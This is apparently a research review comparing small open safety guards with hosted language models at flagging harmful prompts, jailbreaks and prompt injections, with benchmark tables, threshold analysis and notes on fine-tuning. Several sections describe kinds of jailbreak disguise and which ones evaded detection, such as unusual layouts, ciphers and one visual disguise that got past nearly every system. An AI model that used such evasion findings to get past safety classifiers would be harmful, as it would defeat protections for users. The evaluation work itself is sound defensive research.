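The plain test has 1,400 prompts. Each of 11 harm categories, such as cyberattacks, privacy and self-harm, has 100 prompts, and the other 300 are harmless everyday requests. In most harm categories, Waibl and colleagues wrote 30 prompts themselves, took 40 from public safety datasets and generated 30 with a Mistral-based model that doesn't refuse harmful instructions. Two of them approved every prompt and kept only clear cases. Every general-purpose model received the same short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, while the guard models used their own formats.

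These are the results for the main systems. Detection and false-positive rates are percentages, averaged over five runs. Times and costs are for one prompt at a time.

| System | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per prompt | Dollars per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small open guards** | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 93.1 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
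| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict mode | 92.7 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 92.5 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 70.4 | 2.0 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Open general-purpose models** | | | | |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9 | 1.7 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| **Closed hosted models** | | | | |
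| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1 | 0.9 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5 | 0.3 | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0 | 0.0 | not timed | not timed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

Waibl and colleagues compared the top five systems in pairs, looking only at harmful prompts that one system caught and the other missed. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 40 prompts that gpt-oss-120b missed, and gpt-oss-120b caught 23 that Qwen3Guard missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. Because they were comparing ten pairs, they required a probability below 0.5%, so the difference isn't significant. Neither is Qwen3Guard's lead over Ministral 3B (46 prompts against 25). The three may still differ, and the best estimate puts Qwen3Guard 1.5 to 2 points ahead of the other two.

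Both of those models are open. The best closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught about 31 fewer harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard and fell outside the top five, so the team didn't test whether the difference between the two was significant. If we treat the two results as independent, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Guards may have trained on some of the public datasets that supplied prompts, but that doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's lead, which is larger on the prompts the team wrote itself. Qwen3Guard caught 91.0% of those, compared with 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81.8% for GPT-5.2. On the prompts from public datasets, the figures were 97.9%, 95.8% and 93.5%.

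### What the hosted models miss

Most of GPT-5.2's deficit comes from two of the eleven categories. It caught 64% of the hate speech prompts and 67% of the self-harm prompts, compared with 85% and 91% for Qwen3Guard. In the other nine categories, GPT-5.2 averaged 94.8% and Qwen3Guard 96.4%, a gap of 1.6 points compared with 5.4 across all eleven. What counts as harmful is debatable in both weak categories. The hate speech prompts are mostly statements rather than requests, and a judge may classify a message about self-harm as a call for help instead of misuse.

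The Claude models show more clearly that a model with a low detection rate can still recognise harm well. Waibl and colleagues also tested the systems on 1,300 pairs of prompts and responses, excluding hate speech. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 64.6% of the harmful prompts but 92.1% of the harmful responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 74.0% and 91.3%. Neither flagged any harmless responses. GPT-5.2 caught 95.4% of the harmful responses, which was not statistically different from Qwen3Guard's rate. The Claude models seem to miss more prompts because they apply a high threshold for calling a prompt harmful.

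The instruction also matters. In a separate experiment on the 1,400 prompts, Waibl and colleagues compared their short instruction with a longer one that asked whether a request broke general usage policies. The share of correct verdicts changed as follows:

| Model | Short instruction | Longer instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% |
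| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% |

Qwen3Guard's rates in the main test work out to 96.0% correct, which Mistral Large 3 would have matched with a different instruction. The team used the same short instruction for every model because it favours none of them, but a deployer would choose the best instruction for their model. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) also found that instructions had large effects in a test on jailbreaks. Every model tested had a higher F1 when it was instructed to write an assessment of the user's intent and the likely harm before giving its verdict.

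### Why this isn't yet a ranking

BELLS-O measures each system at a single threshold, so it can't show which one ranks prompts best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed a quarter of the harmful prompts but flagged no harmless ones. A lower threshold might catch many more harmful prompts while flagging few harmless ones, and the gain from the longer instruction also suggests this.

The guards' figures depend on the threshold too. Outside strict mode, Qwen3Guard 8B would have caught only 82.3% of the harmful prompts, fewer than every closed model except the two Claudes. Its lead over GPT-5.2 depends on strict mode, which doesn't affect how it ranks prompts.

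ROC-AUC equals balanced accuracy for binary verdicts, so we can calculate it from the verdicts alone. It is 0.97 for Qwen3Guard, 0.96 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Graded scores would probably raise all four values, and could raise Claude's the most.

The choice of prompts makes strict mode's false-positive rate look lower than it is. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but these were unambiguous everyday requests. Lek and colleagues found that strict mode flagged about one in five harmless prompts that merely look dangerous. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline prompts to raise false-positive rates for both guards and general-purpose models and to narrow the gap between them, but they didn't measure this. Even for clear cases, 300 prompts are too few to rule out an actual false-positive rate of up to 1.3%.

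The labels don't come from subject experts either. Waibl and colleagues described some of the samples as "expert-curated" in an earlier abstract, but describe them only as curated in the revised paper. They don't report how often the two reviewers agreed. The lack of experts matters less here than it would on ExpGuardTest, because most people can recognise a request for help with stalking. For the same reason, success on these prompts is weak evidence that a model can detect disguised financial fraud or dangerous medical advice.

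### When the judge is related to the prompt generator

In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and placed first by a wide margin. This result was suspicious because the model is so small and another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. Waibl and colleagues suspected that the generator had left statistical patterns in the prompts that a related model could pick up.

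To remove the patterns, they trained a model from a different family to rewrite Mistral-style text in a more human style, and used it on the 380 synthetic prompts. Ministral's detection rate fell three points to 94%, while no other system's rate changed materially. The drop amounts to about 33 prompts, all among the 380 rewritten ones, so Ministral's rate on those fell by nearly 9 points. If rewriting had only made the prompts harder to understand, the other systems' rates should have fallen too.

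The labels of these prompts were correct throughout, so related models can gain an advantage from a test's wording as well as from mistakes in its labels. In the final version, Mistral-based systems still scored 1 to 5 points higher on synthetic prompts than on the rest, but most other systems also scored higher on them, with a median difference of 2.8 points.

A similar problem may remain for Claude. The team used Claude Haiku 4.5 to select the best synthetic prompts before checking them by hand. Haiku caught 77.4% of the synthetic prompts and 57.8% of the others, by far the largest difference for any system. Sonnet 4.6 had the second largest. Haiku may have selected prompts that Claude models catch easily, although the team also instructed it to reject vague ones, which would help any judge. Either way, the selection can't explain why the Claude models trail the guards.

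### Speed and cost

Qwen3Guard 8B took about 0.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.0 for GPT-5.2 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, because the team ran most guards on its own rented hardware and didn't count network time, while its timings for hosted models include the round trip to the provider. Among systems reached through an API, the specialised ones were still about three times faster.

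Cost depends more on how a deployer runs the model than on the kind of model. Qwen3Guard cost about a quarter as much as GPT-5.2, but three times as much as GPT-5-nano, when it processed one prompt at a time on a rented H100 graphics card. Processing 512 prompts at a time on a cheaper card cut its cost from 13 cents to less than half a cent per 1,000 prompts, under a hundredth of GPT-5.2's cost. Deployers get that saving only if they have enough traffic to keep the card busy. The paper's earlier abstract called specialised systems roughly ten times cheaper, but the revised version drops that claim.

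### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks change the request's spelling, language or layout. Others add a story or an appeal to authority, or put the request among harmless questions.

Waibl and colleagues tested 14 general-purpose models and five dedicated detectors on 19,049 prompts from four collections. Two of the collections are their own, made by applying wrappers to plain requests, and two are public. They also wrapped harmless requests and labelled the results harmless, because they wanted to measure whether a system detects harmful intent. This table gives the average rates over the collections, in percent, with balanced accuracy calculated from them:

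| System | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 15.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 12.5 | 87.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 88.2 | 14.7 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9 | 15.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7 | 14.4 | 81.7 |
| Ministral 3B (open) | 74.4 | 29.3 | 72.6 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 72.7 | 58.5 | 57.1 |
| Lakera Guard (detector) | 95.3 | 81.9 | 56.7 |
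| LLM Guard (detector) | 63.4 | 50.4 | 56.5 |

Lakera Guard, a commercial service, has the highest detection rate, but it also flags four in five of the harmless prompts. The other two detectors in the table, both versions of Llama Prompt Guard 2, flag fewer harmless prompts (roughly 26% and 31%) but catch only about half of the harmful ones. By balanced accuracy, all three are only slightly better than chance. The median false-positive rate is 50.4% for the dedicated detectors and 14.2% for the general-purpose models.

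The ranking reverses because these detectors respond mainly to the wrapper. With one kind of wrapper, which gives the request an unusual layout, PIGuard and Lakera Guard flagged every prompt, harmful or harmless. When the request was placed among ordinary questions and answers, where the layout didn't look suspicious, PIGuard caught fewer than 7% of the harmful prompts. GPT-5.2 caught about 93% of them and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. But unusual layouts cause errors in general-purpose models too. GPT-5.2 flagged 48% of the harmless prompts in the unusual layout, and one visual disguise got past nearly every system, with a median detection rate of 11.6%.

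The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors, which are designed to spot attempts at manipulation. A deployer might well want to block anyone who uses a jailbreak wrapper, whatever is inside it. In the prompt injection test, where an attacker plants text to take over an application's instructions, the task is to detect the manipulation itself. PIGuard caught 92.1% of these attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%. The general-purpose models were also at a disadvantage because their instruction covered harm but didn't mention injection.

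The jailbreak figures are less certain than those for plain requests because they come from a single run, and one collection applies hundreds of wrappers to just ten harmful requests and one harmless sentence. Because its results cluster, the team estimates that its 8,233 harmful prompts are equivalent to only about 155 independent ones. The difference in false positives doesn't depend on that collection. In the team's other collection, which starts from 100 harmless requests, the median false positive rate is about 52% for the detectors and 9% for the general-purpose models.

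Some of the hosted results measure the provider's safety filter as well as the model. Anthropic's filter blocked 3,968 of the 21,277 jailbreak and injection prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the team counted each block as a "harmful" verdict. Without the blocked prompts, Sonnet's false-positive rate on jailbreaks would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%. Counting the blocks is reasonable because API customers receive them too.

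### The missing test of content guards

Waibl and colleagues tested each specialised system only on its main task, so they did not test Qwen3Guard, WildGuard or Granite Guardian, which had led on plain requests, on jailbreaks. Developers train these content guards to recognise harm rather than manipulation, so the results don't show that small guards lose to hosted models on jailbreaks.

Two results suggest that such guards would do better than the dedicated detectors. Lek and colleagues ran content guards on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one such word and 3.5% of those with three, while Llama Guard 4 flagged between 0% and 2.7%. Granite Guardian made more errors, and its rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. The guards usually didn't flag a prompt for suspicious words alone, though this is a much milder test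 than a full jailbreak wrapper.

The second result is for WildJailbreak, one of the public collections in BELLS-O. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents Arbiter, a guard trained on the harm labels of WildGuardMix. Arbiter caught 96.2% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, and its F1 of 97.6% implies it wrongly flagged about 16 of the 210 harmless ones (8%). In BELLS-O, GPT-5.2 caught 98.7% but flagged 32.4% of the harmless prompts. The Allen Institute for AI published both WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so Arbiter may have trained on similar attacks. Still, its result shows a guard trained on harm labels can separate harmful from harmless requests inside a wrapper.

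Ministral 3B is the closest thing to a small content judge that BELLS-O tested on jailbreaks, though it isn't a trained guard. It caught more harmful prompts than GPT-5.2 on plain requests, but on jailbreaks its detection rate was 16 points lower and it flagged almost twice as many harmless prompts. Small size may therefore hurt detection more when the harm is disguised. Running Qwen3Guard on the same jailbreaks would show how much safety training makes up for this.

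### Agent logs and custom policies

A second comparison uses a much smaller guard. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, took the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and trained it on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a longer conversation and the log of an AI agent's actions. They compared the result, UniGuard-0.6B, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three benchmarks. These are the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

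| Model | ATBench (agent logs) | PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with a written policy) | DynaBench (interactions with a custom policy) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 75.1 |

UniGuard matches GPT-5.2 on ATBench and comes close on DynaBench, but trails it by 17 points on PolicyGuardBench. It slightly outscores Claude Sonnet 4.5 on average. Pham and colleagues describe UniGuard as competitive with both models, which is fair for Claude but generous to UniGuard in the comparison with GPT-5.2.

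The near tie on ATBench may also mean less than it seems. On a test where half the cases are unsafe, a system that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. Scores of about 66 could therefore come from a guard that separates safe from unsafe cases quite well or hardly at all. A ranking measure would show which, but the hosted models' APIs returned no token probabilities, and the team published only F1 for those models.

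None of the three benchmarks consists of ordinary user prompts. Pham and colleagues did test UniGuard on four prompt sets, where its F1 stayed within about one point of the original Qwen3Guard's, but they didn't run the hosted models there. Their results show that a very small guard can approach a hosted model on unfamiliar formats after suitable training, but not how the two compare on the prompts that most guards have to judge.

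### Newer hosted models

All the hosted models in these two comparisons are older than the strongest available in December 2026. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February 2026. GPT-5.4, the newest in BELLS-O, came out in March 2026 and was included only in the jailbreak and injection tests. By October, researchers were using Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API for *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), and *CLASHarness* (2026) had tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash as computer-using agents.

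No published test seems to compare these newer models with small guards on user prompts. The study of agent memories included Claude Opus 5.5 but tested a different kind of text. A November comparison in *Exstill* (2026) includes Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and other open guards, but no hosted frontier model.

On plain requests, a newer model can improve only slightly on Qwen3Guard 8B, which missed 56 of the 1,100 harmful prompts in BELLS-O and flagged no harmless ones. Even a perfect judge would beat its detection rate by only 5.1 points. Of the misses, 36 are in hate speech, self-harm, and a category that covers cheating and spam, where some labels are debatable. A harder set with borderline or specialist prompts could show a larger difference.

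Jailbreaks leave more room for improvement, since GPT-5.2 missed about a tenth of the harmful prompts and flagged a sixth of the harmless ones. The newer GPT-5.4 flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed more harmful ones, so balanced accuracy barely changed. We would expect this if GPT-5.4 ranked prompts in much the same order as GPT-5.2 but had a higher threshold for flagging them.

Results for a hosted model can also change without a new release. GPT-5.2's detection rate on plain requests was 4.3 points lower in the five repeated runs than in a single run about six months earlier, under the same model identifier. Waibl and colleagues couldn't find the cause. The rate changed by less than 1.5 points for most of the guards they ran on their own hardware.

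## Does a larger guard rank better?

Within a family of guards, larger versions usually score slightly higher, and most of the gain comes by about 4 billion parameters. Across families, size predicts scores poorly, and some guards with under a billion parameters beat others with 12 or 20 billion.

The three sizes of Qwen3Guard share their training data and definition of harm, so differences in their results come mostly from size. Llama Guard differs from Qwen3Guard in training data, definition of harm and default threshold as well as size, so a difference between their results could come from any of these.

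### Different sizes of the same guard

Three groups tested several sizes side by side. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports average F1 on seven public sets of prompts for Astroware's own guard and several others. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ran 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, none of them their own. Three large language models labelled the prompts by majority vote. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, tested published guards alongside their own, which they built by further training an existing family called GuardReasoner. These are the F1 scores on prompts, multiplied by 100:

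| Guard (sizes) | Test | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | Seven public sets | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | TRACE | 85.5 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode (0.6B, 4B, 8B) | REALGUARD's tests | 74.0 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| HaloGuard (0.8B, 4B) | Seven public sets | 90.9 | – | 92.1 |
| GuardReasoner (1B, 3B, 8B) | REALGUARD's tests | 77.6 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
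| REALGUARD (1B, 3B, 8B) | REALGUARD's tests | 79.3 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (0.6B, 8B) | TRACE | 88.2 | – | 88.3 |
| PolyGuard (0.5B, 8B) | TRACE | 83.5 | – | 91.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B, 8B) | TRACE | 48.4 | – | 73.1 |
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B) | TRACE | 49.4 | – | 60.5 |

Qwen3Guard gains between 0.9 and 2.8 points from 0.6B to 4B, and almost nothing from 4B to 8B. Differences this small can come from chance in training. Liu and colleagues trained each size of REALGUARD three times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points at 3B and 0.7 at 8B. The 1.5-point gain from 3B to 8B could therefore be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the 3.5-point gain from 1B to 8B. The other scores in the table lack repeated training runs, so HaloGuard's gain of 1.2 points is uncertain too.

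The biggest gains are in families that started with low scores. Flagging every prompt in TRACE would give an F1 of about 70, higher than both ShieldGemmas and the small Llama Guard 3. Which ShieldGemma scores higher depends on the test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) gives each of 35 guards a single score combined from 19 groups of benchmarks. On that score, ShieldGemma's 9B version was behind its 2B version (0.491 against 0.525), and SingGuard's 4B version was well behind its 2B version (0.634 against 0.755). Oblakov and colleagues warn that an unexpectedly low result may come from how they ran a model.

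There is little evidence on specialist prompts. ExpGuard's 1.5B version scored 3.7 points below the 7B version on ExpGuardTest, a larger difference than most in the table, but both had trained on prompts similar to those in the test.

### Better ordering or a different threshold?

When F1 changes with model size, the cause may be only a different threshold, as Qwen3Guard shows. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines a strict mode and a loose mode, and only the loose mode counts "controversial" prompts as safe. In Liu and colleagues' tests, switching the 8B model from strict to loose raised its F1 from 76.5 to 83.7, a much larger gain than any increase in size produced.

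The choice of mode can even reverse the apparent effect of size. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the report on another Alibaba guard, gives these average scores for Qwen3Guard on a multilingual test:

| Mode | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 79.9 | 79.6 | 78.9 |
| Loose | 82.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 |

The larger models look slightly worse in strict mode and clearly better in loose mode. The pattern reverses on the Chinese test set of *CHILLGuard* (2026). In the first three harm categories, going from 0.6B to 4B lowers Qwen3Guard's F1 by 3 to 4 points in loose mode and raises it by about as much in strict mode. Larger models using the "controversial" label more often would explain both patterns. Qwen3Guard's own report averages the better mode's score on each benchmark. This favours every size, because a deployer would need labelled prompts to know which mode to choose.

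Error rates are more informative than F1 here. If a larger guard makes fewer errors of both kinds, a different threshold can't be the reason, so it must be ordering the prompts better, at least near its own threshold. Oblakov and colleagues report both rates for Russian prompts, in their original form and after disguises such as transliteration, inserted symbols or typing on the wrong keyboard layout:

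| Guard | False-positive rate, original | Unsafe missed, original | False-positive rate, disguised | Unsafe missed, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 9% | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 3% | 12% | 5% | 31% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 3% | 10% | 3% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9% | 32% | 13% | 27% |
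| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% | 43% | 8% | 38% |

This is the best evidence that size improves the ordering itself. Both error rates fall from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the largest on both kinds of prompt, and the larger YuFeng-XGuard is as good as or better than the smaller one on every measure. The authors' company, HiveTraceLab, makes a competing guard, but it has no obvious reason to favour one size of Alibaba's models over another. The larger Llama Guard 3 flags fewer prompts of every kind than the smaller one, so these figures can't show whether it orders them better.

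On English prompts from Aegis 2.0, a public moderation dataset, size made almost no difference to the Alibaba guards. Qwen3Guard's F1 was 0.85, 0.86 and 0.86 from smallest to largest, and YuFeng-XGuard's was 0.86 and 0.85. Size may help more when the language or form of a prompt is unusual. It may also help slightly on plain requests, since in BELLS-O the 8B Qwen3Guard caught 2.2 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the 0.6B version and flagged slightly fewer harmless ones.

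A larger model doesn't necessarily make up for too little suitable training data. On the English part of PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test, increasing HaloGuard's size from 0.8B to 4B parameters cut its false-positive rate from 22.1% to 16.1%, while its miss rate stayed at 0.3%. On Indian languages, the false-positive rate fell from 68.5% to 60.7%, but the miss rate rose from 5.8% to 9.3%. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the poor results on these languages to a shortage of suitable training examples.

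Qwen3Guard's F1 rose much more with size on Wu and colleagues' encoded prompts, from 2.4 at 0.6B to 24.8 at 4B and 43.5 at 8B. These prompts hide the request in a cipher or in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Both sizes of ShieldGemma scored higher, at exactly 47.3, but their identical scores suggest that they flagged every prompt. The 8B Qwen3Guard may likewise have beaten the smaller versions only because it flagged more text that it couldn't read.

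None of these groups reports ROC-AUC or average precision for each model size, which would settle much of this question. Oblakov and colleagues give a ROC-AUC only for their own 0.6B guard, which scored 0.985 on a Russian test of paired safe and harmful topics and 0.888 on Aegis 2.0. Choosing the best threshold for each of their development sets would have raised its F1, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, by at most 0.003, so its weakness in English comes mostly from poor ranking. Training a larger version on the same data would show whether size helps, but all their experiments used 0.6B models.

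### A benchmark of 14 guards

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) make the most direct claim that size doesn't matter. They work for Domyn, which has no guard in the comparison. They tested 14 open guards on 79,331 texts and ranked the guards by recall. The 4B Qwen3Guard came first with 83.97%, while Llama Guard 4 (12B) missed two thirds of the unsafe texts and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) missed three quarters. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size was only 0.21, which is not statistically significant.

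Recall is a poor basis for such a ranking because a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. It would also have an F1 of 71, higher than eight of the 14 guards. Fortunately, the benchmark includes 35,938 safe texts, so we can calculate false-positive rates from the published precision and recall:

| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8B) | 77% | 31% | 73% |
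| Granite Guardian (8B) | 69% | 25% | 72% |
| DuoGuard (0.5B) | 64% | 24% | 70% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), strict mode | 84% | 46% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard (4B), loose mode | 47% | 7% | 70% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45% | 12% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33% | 11% | 61% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 25% | 7% | 59% |

Qwen3Guard leads on recall partly because it flags nearly half of the safe texts. The "ROC-AUC" the paper lists for each guard is only the balanced accuracy of its verdicts, and Qwen3Guard ranks seventh by that measure.

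The correlation with size is just as sensitive to the choice of measure. If we use balanced accuracy instead of recall, it rises to about 0.6. Much of that comes from the three smallest models, which are older types of classifier for toxicity, politeness and hate speech. Without them, the correlation is about −0.3. We can't isolate the effect of size with fourteen guards that differ in so many other ways.

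Even so, cautious thresholds don't fully explain why the two largest guards did badly. In loose mode, the 4B Qwen3Guard flags about the same share of safe texts as gpt-oss-safeguard but catches nearly twice as many unsafe ones. It also has higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than Llama Guard 4. On these texts, it separates safe from unsafe better than either larger model.

However, the texts are very different from the prompts that most guards have to judge. About 85% of them, including all the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Their labels come from Google's Perspective API toxicity scores, averaged over each opening and its continuation. Harsh and colleagues evaluated the guards only on the openings, so a label may depend on words that the guard never saw.

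The result also depends on what each developer counts as unsafe. Llama Guard 4 flagged 81% of the violent texts but only 12% of the profane ones, and profanity isn't among the hazards it is meant to detect. Astroware left a similar toxicity test out of HaloGuard's evaluation because an insult isn't a request for dangerous help. On StrongREJECT, a set of 154 harmful requests within the benchmark, Llama Guard 4 flagged 93% and Qwen3Guard only 55%, even in strict mode. Overall recall is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these two models if a deployer mainly wants to stop dangerous requests.

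### A guard with 300 million parameters

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger example of a very small guard doing well. The model has about 0.3 billion parameters. It reads the prompt together with a list of possible labels and scores all the labels at once, instead of writing its verdict as text. On short inputs it took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for the 8B Qwen3Guard on the same graphics card.

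GLiGuard's average F1 on five sets of prompts was 87.7, close to the 89.4 of the larger PolyGuard, the best guard in the comparison. The 8B Qwen3Guard scored 88.7, Llama Guard 4 scored 82.5 and the 27B ShieldGemma scored 69.6. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that data quality, training and specialisation matter more than scale. They work for Fastino Labs, which makes GLiGuard, and they chose GLiGuard's decision rule based on the rule's average score on these same benchmarks. The rule flags a prompt if either the safety label or any category of harm suggests a problem.

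That choice added 0.7 points to the average. It raised the score by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful and extra flags can't be false positives, but lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI Moderation. If we drop the two all-harmful sets and use the safety label alone, GLiGuard averages 82.0, compared with 82.8 for PolyGuard and 81.3 for Qwen3Guard. GLiGuard's good result therefore doesn't depend on that choice, though one of the three remaining sets comes from the same source as its training data.

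GLiGuard did less well in Oblakov and colleagues' larger collection of tests, with a combined score of 0.638 against 0.726 for the 8B Qwen3Guard. Many of those tests are in Russian or other languages, and GLiGuard was trained on an English dataset, so its lower score may be due more to the languages it wasn't trained on than to its smaller size. Either way, a deployer with multilingual traffic can't rely on GLiGuard's English results.

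### Why the gains look small

Some benchmarks are too easy to show a difference between model sizes. In Astroware's comparison, the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 99.0 on SimpleSafetyTests and 98.7 on HarmBench, so a larger model had little room to improve. Without these two sets, Qwen3Guard gains 1.8 points from 0.6B to 8B instead of 1.5, and HaloGuard gains 1.5 instead of 1.2. The easy benchmarks therefore hide only a small part of the gain.

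Wrong labels could hide a larger advantage for bigger guards, since random errors shrink the differences between models. The only direct check is in *HaloGuard 1.0*, where Astroware's label corrections instead halved the 4B model's lead over the 0.8B model, from 1.2 points of F1 to 0.6. A full relabelling might give a different result.

The paper also reports two conflicting sets of error rates for the 4B model, so it is unclear how the extra size helps. One table gives a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, which would mean that the 4B model improves on the 0.8B model mainly by catching more harmful prompts. Another gives 3.5% and 9.6%, which would mean that it improves mainly by raising fewer false alarms.

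The effect of training data is harder to separate from other causes. Wu and colleagues compare Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, which both start from Qwen3 base models but were trained on 1.19 million and 2.80 million examples, respectively. At 8B, YuFeng-XGuard scored 8.5 points higher on models' reasoning and 2.5 points higher on their final responses, but about the same on prompts (88.3 against 88.4). At 0.6B, it scored 2.8 points higher on prompts, which put it level with both 8B models.

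More training data may therefore make up for a very small guard's lack of parameters. Wu and colleagues call the link between data and performance suggestive rather than causal, because the two guards also differ in data quality, labelling and training methods. To separate these influences, researchers would have to train guards of several sizes on different amounts of the same data and publish ranking scores for each.

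## What does tuning a small guard gain, and how far does the gain carry?

Tuning can make a guard with 400 million parameters better at ranking familiar kinds of prompts than an untuned model twenty times its size. On prompts from other sources, the larger model usually ranks better. The best evidence for both findings comes from an experiment whose larger model was an open one with 8 billion parameters. That model is neither hosted nor at the frontier, so the experiment shows how well the gains from tuning carry over to new prompts, but not how small guards compare with hosted frontier models.

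### How tuning works

Developers usually build a guard from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, or tuning for short, they give the model labelled prompts and adjust its parameters to make the correct labels more probable. The adjustments reduce the loss, which for one prompt is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9 but 2.30 if p is 0.1, so confident mistakes influence training the most.

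Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices beside them. Where the original model uses a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the tuned model uses:

W + (α/√r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α controls the strength of the update. If W is 1,024 by 1,024 and r is 16, A and B together contain 32,768 numbers, about 3% as many as W. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. The original version of LoRA divides α by r instead of by the square root of r, which weakens the updates when r is large. LoRA takes less memory than full fine-tuning. A deployer can also keep one copy of the base model and switch between sets of added matrices.

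Developers also choose what the model is trained to output. A guard with a classification head only has to choose between two labels, while one that writes its verdict has to make the right word more probable than every other token in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Developers can also train the guard to write a sentence explaining the verdict after giving it, and the loss then sums −log p over every token of both. Because the explanation comes after the verdict, it can't affect the verdict when the guard is in use and can only help by changing what the model learns in training.

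### A controlled comparison

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete and colleagues compared these options while keeping almost everything else the same. They tuned an encoder and a decoder from the Ettin family, each with 400 million parameters. An encoder reads the whole prompt at once, while a decoder reads from left to right, as chat models do. Both models were trained on the same text and have the same number and size of layers.

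The team tuned both on 29,095 human-labeled prompts from Aegis 2.0 and tested them on 1,709 others from the same dataset. They trained each version with 15 random seeds, or nine if it wrote reasons, and averaged the scores. For comparison, they instructed Ministral 3 8B, an open general-purpose model, to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

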